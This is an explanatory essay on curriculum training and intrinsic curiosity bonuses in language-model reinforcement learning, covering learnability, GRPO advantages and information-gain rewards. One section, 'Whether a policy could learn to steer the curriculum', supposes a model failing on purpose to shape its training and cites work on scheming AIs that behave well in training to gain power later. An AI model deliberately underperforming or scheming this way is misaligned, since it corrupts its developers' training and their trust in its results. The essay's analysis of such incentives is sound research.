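# Whether curriculum-trained language models come to seek learnable problems

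## Curricula, intrinsic bonuses and what it means to seek learnable problems

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers first applied it to large language models at scale in 2022, to fit their answers to human preferences, and it has since become central to training models to reason through mathematics and write code. The training is expensive, and a model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so many developers pick problems that the model solves only some of the time. Other methods add a bonus to the score for novelty, uncertainty or information gained.

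Both practices look a little like what people call curiosity or a taste for a challenge. This raises the question of whether a model trained with them will, when it can choose, pick problems it can half solve or situations where it will learn something new. The answer depends on how each practice acts on the model and on what "seeking" means, since the word covers several tendencies, and a model could have one without the others.

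### How a model learns from checkable answers

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the general terms of reinforcement learning to language models. The policy, meaning the rule by which a system acts, is the model itself. Given a problem and what it has written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem. The reward is a number that grades the rollout, and it usually arrives only at the end. When a program can check the answer, by comparing it with a known result or by running tests on code, the reward is most often 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise.

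In each round of training on a problem, the model generates a group of rollouts, commonly 16, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The checker scores them. The training program then computes each rollout's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one an advantage of −0.25. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides these numbers by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the computing time spent on that problem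 doesn't change the model.

### Pass rate and learnability

The share of the policy's own attempts at a problem that succeed is the pass rate, *p*. From it comes a simple measure of how useful the problem is for training, called learnability:

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

Learnability is the variance of a score that equals 1 with probability *p*, the model's pass rate, and 0 otherwise. It peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 0.5 and falls to zero when the pass rate is 0 or 1. A problem the model solves 10% of the time therefore has the same learnability, 0.09, as one it solves 90% of the time.

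Part of the case for training on problems with intermediate pass rates is that they waste fewer rollouts. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) point out in *Goldilocks RL* that, at a pass rate of *p*, a group of *G* rollouts comes out all right or all wrong with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With 16 rollouts, that happens about 3 times in 100,000 at a pass rate of 0.5, about 19 percent of the time at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 85 percent of the time at 0.01.

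Learnability also affects the size of the update. In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove that, for several common algorithms, the expected improvement from one small update is at most proportional to learnability. This is only an upper bound, and it assumes that certain terms in the calculation are uncorrelated. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes learnability from this bound. Mahrooghi and colleagues derive a different bound for GRPO that grows with the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), giving 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 at the pass rates above. This bound also peaks at a pass rate of one half, but falls off more gently on either side. Mahrooghi and colleagues present their analysis as a simplified intuition, which seems appropriate.

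Whether a problem is learnable depends on both the problem and the policy attempting it, so it can change during training while the problem's topic stays the same. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) followed 1,495 grade-school mathematics problems through one training run, using 32 attempts for each pass-rate estimate, and found that individual pass rates shifted substantially and sometimes reversed direction. A model could come to favor geometry by recognizing geometry, but to favor learnable problems as such, it would need some estimate of its own chances of success, and it would have to update that estimate as it changed.

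### A curriculum, step by step

Here, a curriculum is a rule outside the policy that decides which problems the policy trains on and when. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, by Foster and colleagues, is a clear example because its method follows the formula almost literally.

At each training step, the program draws a pool of candidate problems, usually four times as many as it will train on. The policy attempts each candidate eight times. The program estimates the pass rate by dividing the number of successes by eight, then computes learnability from that estimate. A problem solved four times scores 0.25, one solved three or five times scores about 0.23, one solved once or seven times scores about 0.11, and one solved every time or not at all scores zero. The program keeps the highest-scoring quarter of the candidates and runs an ordinary round of training on them. At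 the next step, it draws new candidates and tests them against the updated policy, without using earlier estimates. The policy's only part in the selection is to attempt the candidates. It doesn't receive their pass rates, and the discarded problems have no effect on its parameters.

Foster and colleagues tried this on two small models (1 and 1.5 billion parameters) with three learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimates expected reward with a second network, while VinePPO uses extra rollouts. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ORZ57K mixes 57,000 questions from several sources.

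| Algorithm | Training problems | Test accuracy without the curriculum | Test accuracy with it | Reduction in steps to the best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5-fold |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9-fold |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2-fold |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3-fold |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5-fold |

The gains in accuracy are modest, between 1.6 and 2.7 points, and the reduction in training steps is larger. Testing candidate problems makes each step slower, however. A PPO step took 280 seconds with the curriculum and 220 without, so training on MATH with 2.5 times fewer steps took roughly half the time. Testing added little time for VinePPO, which already draws many rollouts. On MATH, the program picked problems with shorter reference solutions early and problems with longer ones later, although it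 never consulted those solutions.

The method also has limits. When the model approached 95 percent accuracy on its GSM8K training problems, the program struggled to find learnable ones and needed a pool eight times the batch size. Test accuracy stayed below 60 percent throughout. A model that had already gone through heavy reinforcement learning barely improved, even on batches of highly learnable problems. The experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a model trained on half-solved problems would seek out more of them.

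Curricula of this general type have since become common, though developers differ in how they choose problems. Mahrooghi and colleagues avoid testing candidate questions by training a separate network, the selector, to predict from a question's text how much the rewards will vary. The program usually takes the candidate with the highest prediction and sometimes picks at random. After the policy attempts the question, the program trains the selector on the observed spread of rewards. On a collection of more than 3 million mathematics problems, five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28 to 64 percent fewer steps and finished about 3 to 4 points higher, on equal hardware. The selector learns to recognize half-solvable problems, and its weights are separate from those of the model that learns mathematics.

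The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same idea to train a complete model. One stage used 400 problem generators, each with an adjustable difficulty setting. Before the stage began, the developers searched for the setting at which the model solved half the problems from each generator. During training, the program raised the difficulty by one level when the pass rate went above 0.7 and lowered it when every rollout failed. After 400 steps, the model moved on to mathematics and code, and finally to chat and instruction-following.

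The details vary even among Nvidia's Nemotron models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers dropped problems that the starting model always solved, then steadily lowered the target pass rate. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also used a curriculum built on a bell curve of target pass rates. For a later version specialized in olympiad proofs, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports keeping the 9,597 problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts. *VCRL* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba, sets a threshold on reward variance that, after the first 20 steps, admits only problems with 5 to 11 correct rollouts out of 16. It also stores such problems in a memory bank for reuse. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) keeps problems with pass rates in a band such as 0.25 to 0.75.

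It is not settled that a pass rate of one half is the best one to train at. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a curriculum that stayed in a medium band of difficulty reached 64.5 percent on GSM8K, one that moved on to a somewhat harder band reached 65.9 percent, and one that went harder still reached 64.1 percent. The differences are small and come from three random seeds on one set of problems. Still, curriculum-trained models do not all get the same mix of difficulty. If curricula leave models with a preference for the difficulty they supply, an experiment should find that models trained toward low pass rates prefer harder problems than models held near one half.

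### Changing the reward instead

An intrinsic bonus enters at another point in the process. In its general form, the reward for a rollout becomes

*R* = *r* + *λb*

where *r* is the task's own score, *b* is the bonus and *λ* is a number that sets how much the bonus counts. "Intrinsic" means that *b* does not come from success at the task. Yang and colleagues list errors in predicting what comes next, information gain and disagreement between models as the classical choices. Work on language models in 2026 includes *ExTra* (2026), which measures novelty by how far apart reasoning paths lie in meaning. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) works with the opposite sign and penalizes observations that add nothing to what the agent knows.

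A model trying to repair a faulty program might fail in all four of its attempts, but in two of them first run a diagnostic that shows where the fault is. If the task score is the only reward, all four attempts earn 0 and there is no update, whether the problem came from a curriculum or was picked at random. If a revealing observation also earns a bonus of 1, weighted by *λ* = 0.2, the two attempts with the diagnostic earn 0.2 each and the other two earn 0. The average is 0.1, so the advantages are +0.1 for the attempts with the diagnostic and −0.1 for those without. The update makes the model more likely to run the diagnostic, even though no attempt repaired the program.

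Training of this sort aims to maximize the average reward over problems drawn from some collection and over the policy's attempts at them. A curriculum changes which problems are drawn, while a bonus changes the reward an output receives. *Actor-Curator* (2026) makes this separation explicit for curricula. It keeps the learning algorithm, reward model and rollout method fixed and varies only the selection of problems. A curriculum still affects the policy, since a model trained on different problems learns different things. Whether the model could also learn a preference for the problems the curriculum selects is an open question, and the answer depends on how credit for a reward reaches the policy.

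Combining the two by giving the policy a bonus equal to the learnability of each problem it receives would have no effect under the group comparison described above. Every rollout on the same problem would get the same bonus, so the average would rise by that amount and the advantages would not change. A bonus shapes behavior only if it differs between the attempts being compared, so learnability could matter in this way only if the policy helped choose or invent the problem.

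Real training runs combine these elements, and the labels can mislead. Alongside its curriculum, the ZAYA1-8B run added a reward term that favored shorter correct answers. The term has the form of a bonus, and its size depends on the pass rate, but it rewards brevity rather than novelty or information. Yang and colleagues use "curriculum" broadly enough to include schedules that change the reward during training, such as partial credit early and all-or-nothing scoring later. Researchers studying inherited preferences would need to look at what a given run rewarded, regardless of what its developers called it.

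### What would count as seeking

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone struck it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a model has a learnability-seeking disposition if it tends to choose problems of intermediate pass rate when neither its instructions nor the needs of the task determine the choice. The tendency is stable if it persists when the options are reworded or reordered and when the subject changes. A model could have this disposition without enjoying such problems or finding easy ones dull.

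Four tendencies are easy to confuse. One is a preference for certain problems over others. For example, a model that can work on any fault in a list of software faults may pick one it would repair about half the time over others that are trivial or hopeless. This preference can be observed only when the model has a choice of problems.

Seeking information is different from preferring learnable problems. A model seeks information when it chooses actions or situations that reduce its uncertainty, for instance by reading a log before changing the code. Foster and colleagues give an example of the difference when they list their method's weaknesses. A model asked whether a coin just landed heads or tails will be right half the time, so learnability is at its maximum even though there is nothing to learn. Looking up a train time is the opposite case. A model with a timetable almost never fails,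 so learnability is close to zero, but the lookup removes real uncertainty.

Persistence is continued work on a problem the model already has, so it doesn't show which problems the model would choose. A model that makes thirty attempts to repair a fault may have been assigned it, and might have chosen an easier one if asked. Expecting every problem to have a solution is a belief, which is different from both persistence and a preference for certain problems. Given a report of a fault that does not exist, a model with this belief proposes a repair instead of answering that nothing is wrong, and it may do so on its first attempt, without persisting. Curricula that discard problems with no successful rollouts could plausibly encourage this belief without creating a preference for hard problems.

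Each of the first two tendencies can also be instrumental, if the seeking helps with the task at hand, or terminal, if it continues when it doesn't help. Reading an error log to find a fault is instrumental. If the model keeps opening logs after the repair is finished and tested, when they could not change anything it has left to do, the seeking is terminal. The same distinction applies to choosing problems. A model told to pick exercises that would make good training material has a reason to choose problems it solves about half the time. But if a model told to solve as many problems as possible in an hour keeps choosing such problems over easy ones, and finishes fewer as a result, the preference no longer serves the task.

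A habit that was useful in training and persists after it stops being useful would count as "terminal", even if it isn't a considered goal. How much the model gives up to follow the habit is a rough measure of the habit's strength. Instrumental information-seeking, by contrast, is part of being competent at almost any task, so seeing a model ask questions and run checks is weak evidence that it is disposed to seek information for its own sake.

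There are four competing views of which dispositions training gives a model. The first is that a curriculum creates no preference for learnable problems, because the policy does not choose the problems and no attempt is rewarded for the choice. The second is that a bonus in the reward can create a disposition to seek novelty or information, because it directly rewards the actions that produce them. The third is that curricula indirectly create related habits, such as persistence or an expectation that problems have solutions, through the kinds of problem they include and leave out. The fourth is that any apparent taste for challenge comes from the assistant character, the consistent personality that a deployed model gets from the human text it learned from and from deliberate training in how to behave.

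## The view that a curriculum leaves no preference for its problems

The first of the four views is that a curriculum never rewards a model for seeking half-solvable problems, no matter how many of them it gives the model. A short derivation makes this claim precise.

### The objective and its gradient

Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the program picks problem *x*. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the policy produces rollout *y* when given that problem, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward. Since rewards are 1 or 0, the expected reward on a problem is its pass rate, *p*(*x*). Training then tries to maximize

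*J* = Σ *q*(*x*) *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) = Σ π(*y* | *x*) *r*(*x*, *y*)

The first sum runs over problems and the second over possible rollouts. Foster and colleagues begin from the same objective. If the program fixes *q*, the model's parameters enter only through π(*y* | *x*). The gradient of *J*, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises *J* fastest, is therefore

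∇*J* = Σ *q*(*x*) ∇*p*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) Σ *r*(*x*, *y*) ∇π(*y* | *x*)

Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the inner sum is an average over the rollouts that the policy actually produces, which makes it possible to estimate from samples:

∇*J* = Σ *q*(*x*) E[*r*(*x*, *y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*)]

The term ∇log π(*y* | *x*) is the direction that makes rollout *y* more likely on problem *x*, and the reward determines how far the parameters move in that direction. The factor *q*(*x*) determines how often the problem contributes. No term moves the parameters to raise *q*(*x*). The problem's text appears only as the input *x*, so this training doesn't make the model more likely to write that text or ask for it.

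One might object that in a curriculum *q* does depend on the policy, because the program picks problems by their pass rates. If training took account of that dependence, the product rule would add a second term:

∇*J* = Σ *q*(*x*) ∇*p*(*x*) + Σ *p*(*x*) ∇*q*(*x*)

The second term would reward the policy for making some problems more likely to be selected. Ordinary curricula omit this term, so at each step the program updates the policy as if the selection had been fixed.

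Suppose the program includes each problem in an update with a probability proportional to its learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate. If training treats that probability as a fixed number, the problem contributes *p*(1 − *p*)∇*p*, which points toward a higher pass rate at every value of *p* between 0 and 1. Problems solved half the time get the most weight. If training instead maximized the product of the learnability and the pass rate, *p*²(1 − *p*), the maximum would lie at a pass rate of two thirds. Above that, failing more often would increase the objective, because it would make the problem more likely to be included. Only this second procedure would reward a policy for keeping problems partly unsolved.

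Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) derive a general version of this result for GRPO in *Prompts Live on an Arc*. As long as the selection weights stay fixed within an update, training performs gradient ascent on a function that never decreases as the pass rate rises, whatever the weights are. For a curriculum centered on a target pass rate, the function is roughly a smoothed count of the problems whose pass rate exceeds the target. A curriculum centered on one half therefore trains the policy to solve as many problems as possible more than half the time. The derivation needs only the chain rule, so it does not depend on the paper's experiments.

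Other analyses of language-model training derive objectives of the same kind. Davis and Recht, in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), show that the simplest policy-gradient method maximizes the average pass rate, that fine-tuning on correct answers alone maximizes something close to its logarithm, and that GRPO maximizes something close to arcsin √*p*. All three functions rise steadily with the pass rate, so none peaks at one half. In *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), drawing extra rollouts for some problems acts as a weight on ∇*p*. For a curriculum that selects problems during training, *SPEED-RL* (2025) derives an objective that depends only on the pass rate. *CurveRL* (2026) describes a curriculum as a time-varying weighting of the problems, which is the role *q* plays in the derivation.

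### What the comparison within a group credits

Calculating the advantages in a GRPO update leads to the same conclusion. If the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and four succeed, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each incorrect one −1. If only one succeeds, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331, so the correct rollout has an advantage of about +2.65 and the seven others about −0.38 each.

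| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each incorrect rollout | Sum over the group | Standard deviation of the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight. If only one attempt succeeds, it then gets +2.47 and each of the seven failures gets −0.35, as in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). These eight values also sum to zero, apart from rounding.

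Because the advantages of the eight rollouts sum to zero, the update does not reinforce anything they have in common, including the fact that they are attempts at this problem. If all eight open with the same sentence, perhaps a remark that the problem looks interesting, the correct rollouts make that sentence more likely and the incorrect ones make it less likely. These effects cancel, apart from adjustments for length that some versions of the algorithm make. If the remark appeared only in some rollouts, and those succeeded more often, the update would make it more likely, but only because it went along with success.

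*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the update for one group is exactly the standard deviation of the rewards multiplied by the difference between the mean of ∇log π over the correct rollouts and the mean over the incorrect ones. The difference sets the direction of the update, and the standard deviation scales it by 0.5 when four of eight attempts succeed and by 0.33 when one does. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation, scales the difference by the square of the standard deviation instead. This square, 0.25 and 0.11 in the same two cases, is an estimate of learnability from the group's rewards.

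In practice the multiplier is often zero. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. People often enjoy getting better at something, and the enjoyment can draw them back to similar problems. This algorithm, however, does not reward the model for having met a problem, no matter how large an update the problem produces.

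The conclusion does not depend on GRPO either. Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the rollout being scored. PPO and simpler policy-gradient methods use other baselines, but they also compare what the policy did with what it might have done on the problem it received.

### An experiment on actions that rarely occur

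The derivation implies that training can directly strengthen an action only if the policy sometimes takes it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) test how often the policy has to take it. They use a small artificial world because nobody knows exactly what earlier training made likely in an ordinary language model.

In one set of text puzzles, an agent has to leave a room by removing obstacles such as a locked chest, and each obstacle has two possible tools. A familiar tool, say a key, normally works 80 percent of the time. In a small share of games, the rule has changed so that the key never works and the other tool, say a hammer, does. A failed attempt always produces the same message, so the agent can't tell bad luck from a changed rule. If the rule changes in 5 percent of games, the probability that it has changed in this one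 rises to 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. The hammer is the better choice when that probability is above about 44 percent, so an ideal agent switches after the key fails twice.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated 9 million such games, played by a program that followed these probabilities, and trained small language models on them from scratch. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters. The researchers could read off the exact probability that a model would switch and make switching as rare as they liked by changing the games. They then trained the models with GRPO, omitting the division by the standard deviation, and rewarded them for leaving the room in time.

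When switching was common in the games, reinforcement learning made the models more decisive. After two failures of a reliable rule, the average probability of switching rose from 56 to 77 percent. After one failure, when switching was still premature, it fell from 22 to 10 percent. When the early switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training in those runs cut the model's small initial probability of switching early by a quarter to a half, because the familiar tool kept earning rewards and the other almost never did.

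Between these extremes, the outcome depended on how many groups contained at least one attempt that switched and won. If a single attempt does so with probability *s*, a group of *N* attempts contains at least one such attempt with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. Summing this over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of such groups, which the researchers could calculate from the starting model before any reinforcement learning. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% when the expected number was about 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was about 80. If *s* is 1 in 1,000 and each group has 16 attempts, a run needs roughly 2,200 groups for the expected number to reach 35.

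The count of successful groups also predicted results that the number of attempts could not explain. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. At a level of rarity where every earlier run had failed, the researchers gave 20 new runs four or eight times the budget. The count predicted about 15 successes, and 15 occurred. Twelve changes to the training method, including model sizes from 1.3 to 85 million parameters, altered the number of groups needed, but the count of successful groups still predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems.

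When an outside curriculum picks the problems, the policy never chooses a half-solvable one, so no group can contain such a choice that wins, and the corresponding count stays at zero however long the run lasts. This extends the result beyond what the experiment measured, since the puzzles offered a choice of tools, not of problems. The models were also tiny, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this setting. But the principle behind the count is much more general than the threshold, because it follows from how the algorithm computes advantages.

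If a model never attempts an action during training, that action can't be directly reinforced, but its probability can still change through something related. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned to switch after failure on the other rules. Across 210 runs that varied how rare switching was, the model learned to switch on none of the rules in 138 runs and on all nine in 53, which suggests that it learned a general skill rather than nine separate ones.

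### Whether a policy could learn to steer the curriculum

Even when a policy does not explicitly choose its problems, it has some influence on which ones it receives. If it fails at a problem half the time, a learnability curriculum is more likely to select that problem again. A policy might in principle learn to fail on purpose to shape its future training, though any benefit would come later and on other problems. Within each update, a deliberate failure has a negative advantage whenever another attempt at the same problem succeeds, so training discourages it.

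Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms respond to delayed effects of this kind. Their agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its present reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point, so it earns more over time by cooperating. The algorithm counted only the present reward, and agents trained with a plain policy gradient almost never learned to cooperate. By analogy, a policy would not learn to fail now even if failing would get it better problems later.

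Two changes to the algorithm altered the result. Agents often cooperated under population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. They cooperated because this method compares agents whose current rewards already reflect their earlier behavior. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, also led to 80 to 90 percent cooperation in three of five runs. It averaged over situations that the agent's own past actions had produced, so cooperating looked better than it was at any single step.

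Joe Carlsmith discusses the same issue in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes what developers call an episode from the period over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. As he understands it, ordinary policy-gradient updates do not favor behavior that led to a better starting point, but he says he remains somewhat confused about this. An agent that doesn't know it has started in a good position will do better than it expected, and training might then give extra credit to the behavior that led there. GRPO largely avoids this because it compares each attempt with the average of a group that starts from the same problem, and a favorable start raises that average as much as it raises each score.

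In performative reinforcement learning, an agent's policy changes its own environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies repeatedly optimizing a policy for the environment that the previous policy produced. Under certain assumptions, this process settles on a policy that is the best response to the environment it creates. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for the policy that performs best when its effect on the environment is also taken into account. A curriculum resembles the first procedure because each update takes the latest selection of problems as given. The policy can become well adapted to the problems it gets without learning to influence their selection.

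Selection between whole training runs is harder to dismiss. Developers compare runs and keep the models that test best, which could favor a policy whose pattern of failures happened to bring it more useful problems. That would be a real but indirect incentive to steer the curriculum. Carlsmith thinks this kind of selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, which seems likely here. A developer chooses among perhaps dozens of models, while the gradient acts on each of them at every training step. The models also differ in many ways that affect test scores more than their patterns of failure do.

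### When the choice becomes an action

The argument depends on one condition: that no reward reaches an output by which the policy selects its problems. Suppose instead that a prompt lists two problems, one the policy solves 90 percent of the time and one it solves 50 percent of the time, and the policy must pick one and attempt it. The choice is now part of the rollout. If the policy picks the easier problem with probability *c*, its expected reward is

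0.9*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*) = 0.5 + 0.4*c*

Training therefore raises *c*, and the policy learns to pick the easy problem. If the reward is instead the learnability of the chosen problem, the expected reward is

0.09*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*) = 0.25 − 0.16*c*

Now training lowers *c*, and the policy learns to pick the half-solvable problem. To learn this preference, the policy needs a reward that can influence its choice of problem and that favors learnable problems over easy ones. A reward for correct answers alone favors the easy ones.

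Models carrying out long tasks already often make choices within a rollout. A model repairing a program may decide which of several faults to work on first, and a reward for the finished repair also trains that decision. Such training should favor whatever order of work leads to success, which will often mean starting with faults that are easy to fix or whose repair makes the rest easier. It should draw the model toward half-solvable faults only if working on them helps finish the task, so any resulting preference would at first be instrumental.

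The argument also fails if gradients flow through the selector, since training would then include the ∇*q* term. The curricula described so far avoid this. Mahrooghi and colleagues do train their selector, but it has its own weights. The argument also fails if the same weights are used to propose and solve problems, because a proposed problem is then an output that a reward can strengthen.

Indirect generalization is still possible when all these conditions hold. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so updates from assigned problems can change what it does when someone later offers it a choice. The derivation shows that the curriculum does not reward a preference for learnable problems, but it does not give the size or direction of these side effects. On one rule, the puzzle model learned to switch without ever having tried it, which shows that the effects can be large.

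## The view that a bonus in the reward can teach seeking

The argument that curricula teach no preference does not apply to a bonus, because a bonus changes the reward that an output receives. According to the second view, this is enough to give a model a disposition to seek novelty or information. The mechanism is hardly in doubt, but different bonuses reward different behaviors, and some called curiosity bonuses reward something other than finding things out.

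### A choice with a bonus attached

Suppose a model picks one problem from a long list and attempts it. It earns 1 for a correct answer, plus a bonus proportional to the learnability of the problem it picked. If that problem has pass rate *p*, the expected reward is

*R* = *p* + 4*λp*(1 − *p*)

The factor of 4 makes the bonus equal to *λ* for a half-solved problem. When *λ* is 0, the model earns most by picking the easiest problem on the list. A small bonus doesn't change this. The slope of *R* is 1 + 4*λ*(1 − 2*p*), so as long as *λ* is at most 1/4, *R* keeps rising until *p* reaches 1. Above 1/4, setting the slope to zero gives the best pass rate:

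*p* = 1/2 + 1/(8*λ*)

| *λ* | Best pass rate to pick | Expected reward there | Expected reward for a problem the model always solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 2.53 | 1 |

The pass rate that earns the most reward approaches one half as the bonus grows but never reaches it, because correct answers still earn reward. If the list has only two problems, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the harder one earns more once *λ* exceeds 0.625. Two models trained with the same kind of bonus could therefore end up with opposite preferences just because their values of *λ* differ.

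The timing of the pass-rate measurements would also matter. If the program kept updating them, the policy would have to keep track of its own chances of success to keep earning the most reward. If the program measured them only at the start, the policy might do just as well by picking a topic that was half-solvable at that point and staying with it for the whole run.

### Bonuses for unusual answers

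Many bonuses apply to a problem that the program has already assigned. In *CDE* (curiosity-driven exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop reinforcement learning from settling too early on a few ways of answering. They first tried to reward rare kinds of reasoning by counting how often each kind occurred. Their program turned each answer into a short code, but most answers got the same code or neighboring ones, so the counts barely distinguished them.

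The method they settled on uses the model's own probabilities. For an answer *o* of *T* tokens to a question *q*, the bonus is

*B* = −(1/*T*) Σ log π(*o*ₜ | *q*, *o*₍<ₜ₎)

This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how improbable a text is under a model. If the tokens of an answer typically have a probability of 0.9, *B* is about 0.11, and if they have a probability of 0.7, it is about 0.36. The program adds the bonus to the score for correctness, *r*, but caps it:

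new reward = *r* + *ω* min(|*r*|/*κ*, *αB*)

Here *κ* sets the cap, *α* rescales the bonus, and *ω* is a weight that can change during training. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, the cap is one half, and *α* and *ω* are both 1, then a confident correct answer earns 1.11 and an unusual correct one 1.36. A confident wrong answer earns −0.89 and an unusual wrong one −0.64. Correct answers always outscore wrong ones, but unusual correct answers gain the most and confident wrong answers lose the most. Dai and colleagues prove that the updates follow the same pattern.

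Dai and colleagues' second bonus, for PPO, is the standard deviation of several estimates of expected reward. They gave PPO's second network, which estimates expected reward, up to 16 output heads and trained each on a different random share of the attempts. The heads' estimates tend to differ more where the heads have had less data. In a simplified mathematical setting, this bonus matches those that older methods gave for rarely visited situations.

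On four sets of competition mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 percent after ordinary GRPO and 50.6 percent with the perplexity bonus. With PPO, using 16 heads raised the average from 46.5 to 48.6 percent, but using two made almost no difference. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This gap disappeared as training went on, but it remained when the perplexity bonus was used.

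Neither bonus specifically rewards getting information. A model that writes an unusual proof receives nothing new from outside, and its uncertainty about the problem need not shrink. The perplexity bonus also weakens its own effect, because reinforcing an unusual answer makes that answer less unusual. It seems likely to teach the model, at most, a tendency to vary its answers. The disagreement bonus is closer to curiosity about unfamiliar subjects, since the heads disagreed more on two sets of problems outside the training data than on the training problems. The program chose the problems in these experiments, but if a policy could choose its own, such a bonus might teach it to pick unfamiliar ones.

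### Bonuses for finding things out

Search agents, which are language models that can query a search engine several times before answering, offer a clearer case. If only the final answer earns a reward, a useful query in a failed attempt earns nothing. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, therefore reward each query according to how much its results help the model predict the answer. Their method needs training questions with known answers. After each turn, which consists of some reasoning, a query and the results, the program supplies the correct answer *a* and computes its average log probability per token under the model. The reward for turn *t* is the change in this quantity:

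gainₜ = log π(*a* | everything up to turn *t*) − log π(*a* | everything up to turn *t* − 1)

Suppose the results of one query raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3, and the results of the next raise it to 0.6. The model receives a reward of log 3 (about 1.10) for the first query and log 2 (about 0.69) for the second. If a query's results lower that probability, the reward is negative. The final answer is scored separately by how many words it shares with the correct one.

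Wang and colleagues trained two models with each reward alone and with both together. The table gives the average word-overlap score on seven sets of questions.

| Reward during training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Rewarding information gain alone worked slightly better than rewarding the answer itself. This bonus rewards getting information even when the final answer is wrong. But only information about the assigned question counts, so a page that explained another subject in depth would earn nothing. The bonus most directly teaches the model to use search as a means, when the results will help it answer.

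What the bonus teaches also depends on which model is used to measure information. *CIGPO* (2026) takes the probabilities from a frozen reference model so that the measure doesn't drift as the policy changes. When the probabilities come from the policy itself, the reward for reading a passage shrinks once the policy has learned the answer. With a frozen reference, the reward stays the same, so training could teach a model to look up things it already knows, which would be closer to terminal seeking.

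*InfoPO* (2026) instead rewards an action according to how much the resulting feedback changes the agent's next action, measured by comparing what the agent would do with and without that feedback. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses information gain to decide which partly finished searches to continue. The gain therefore affects which attempts the policy learns from, much as a curriculum affects which problems the policy gets.

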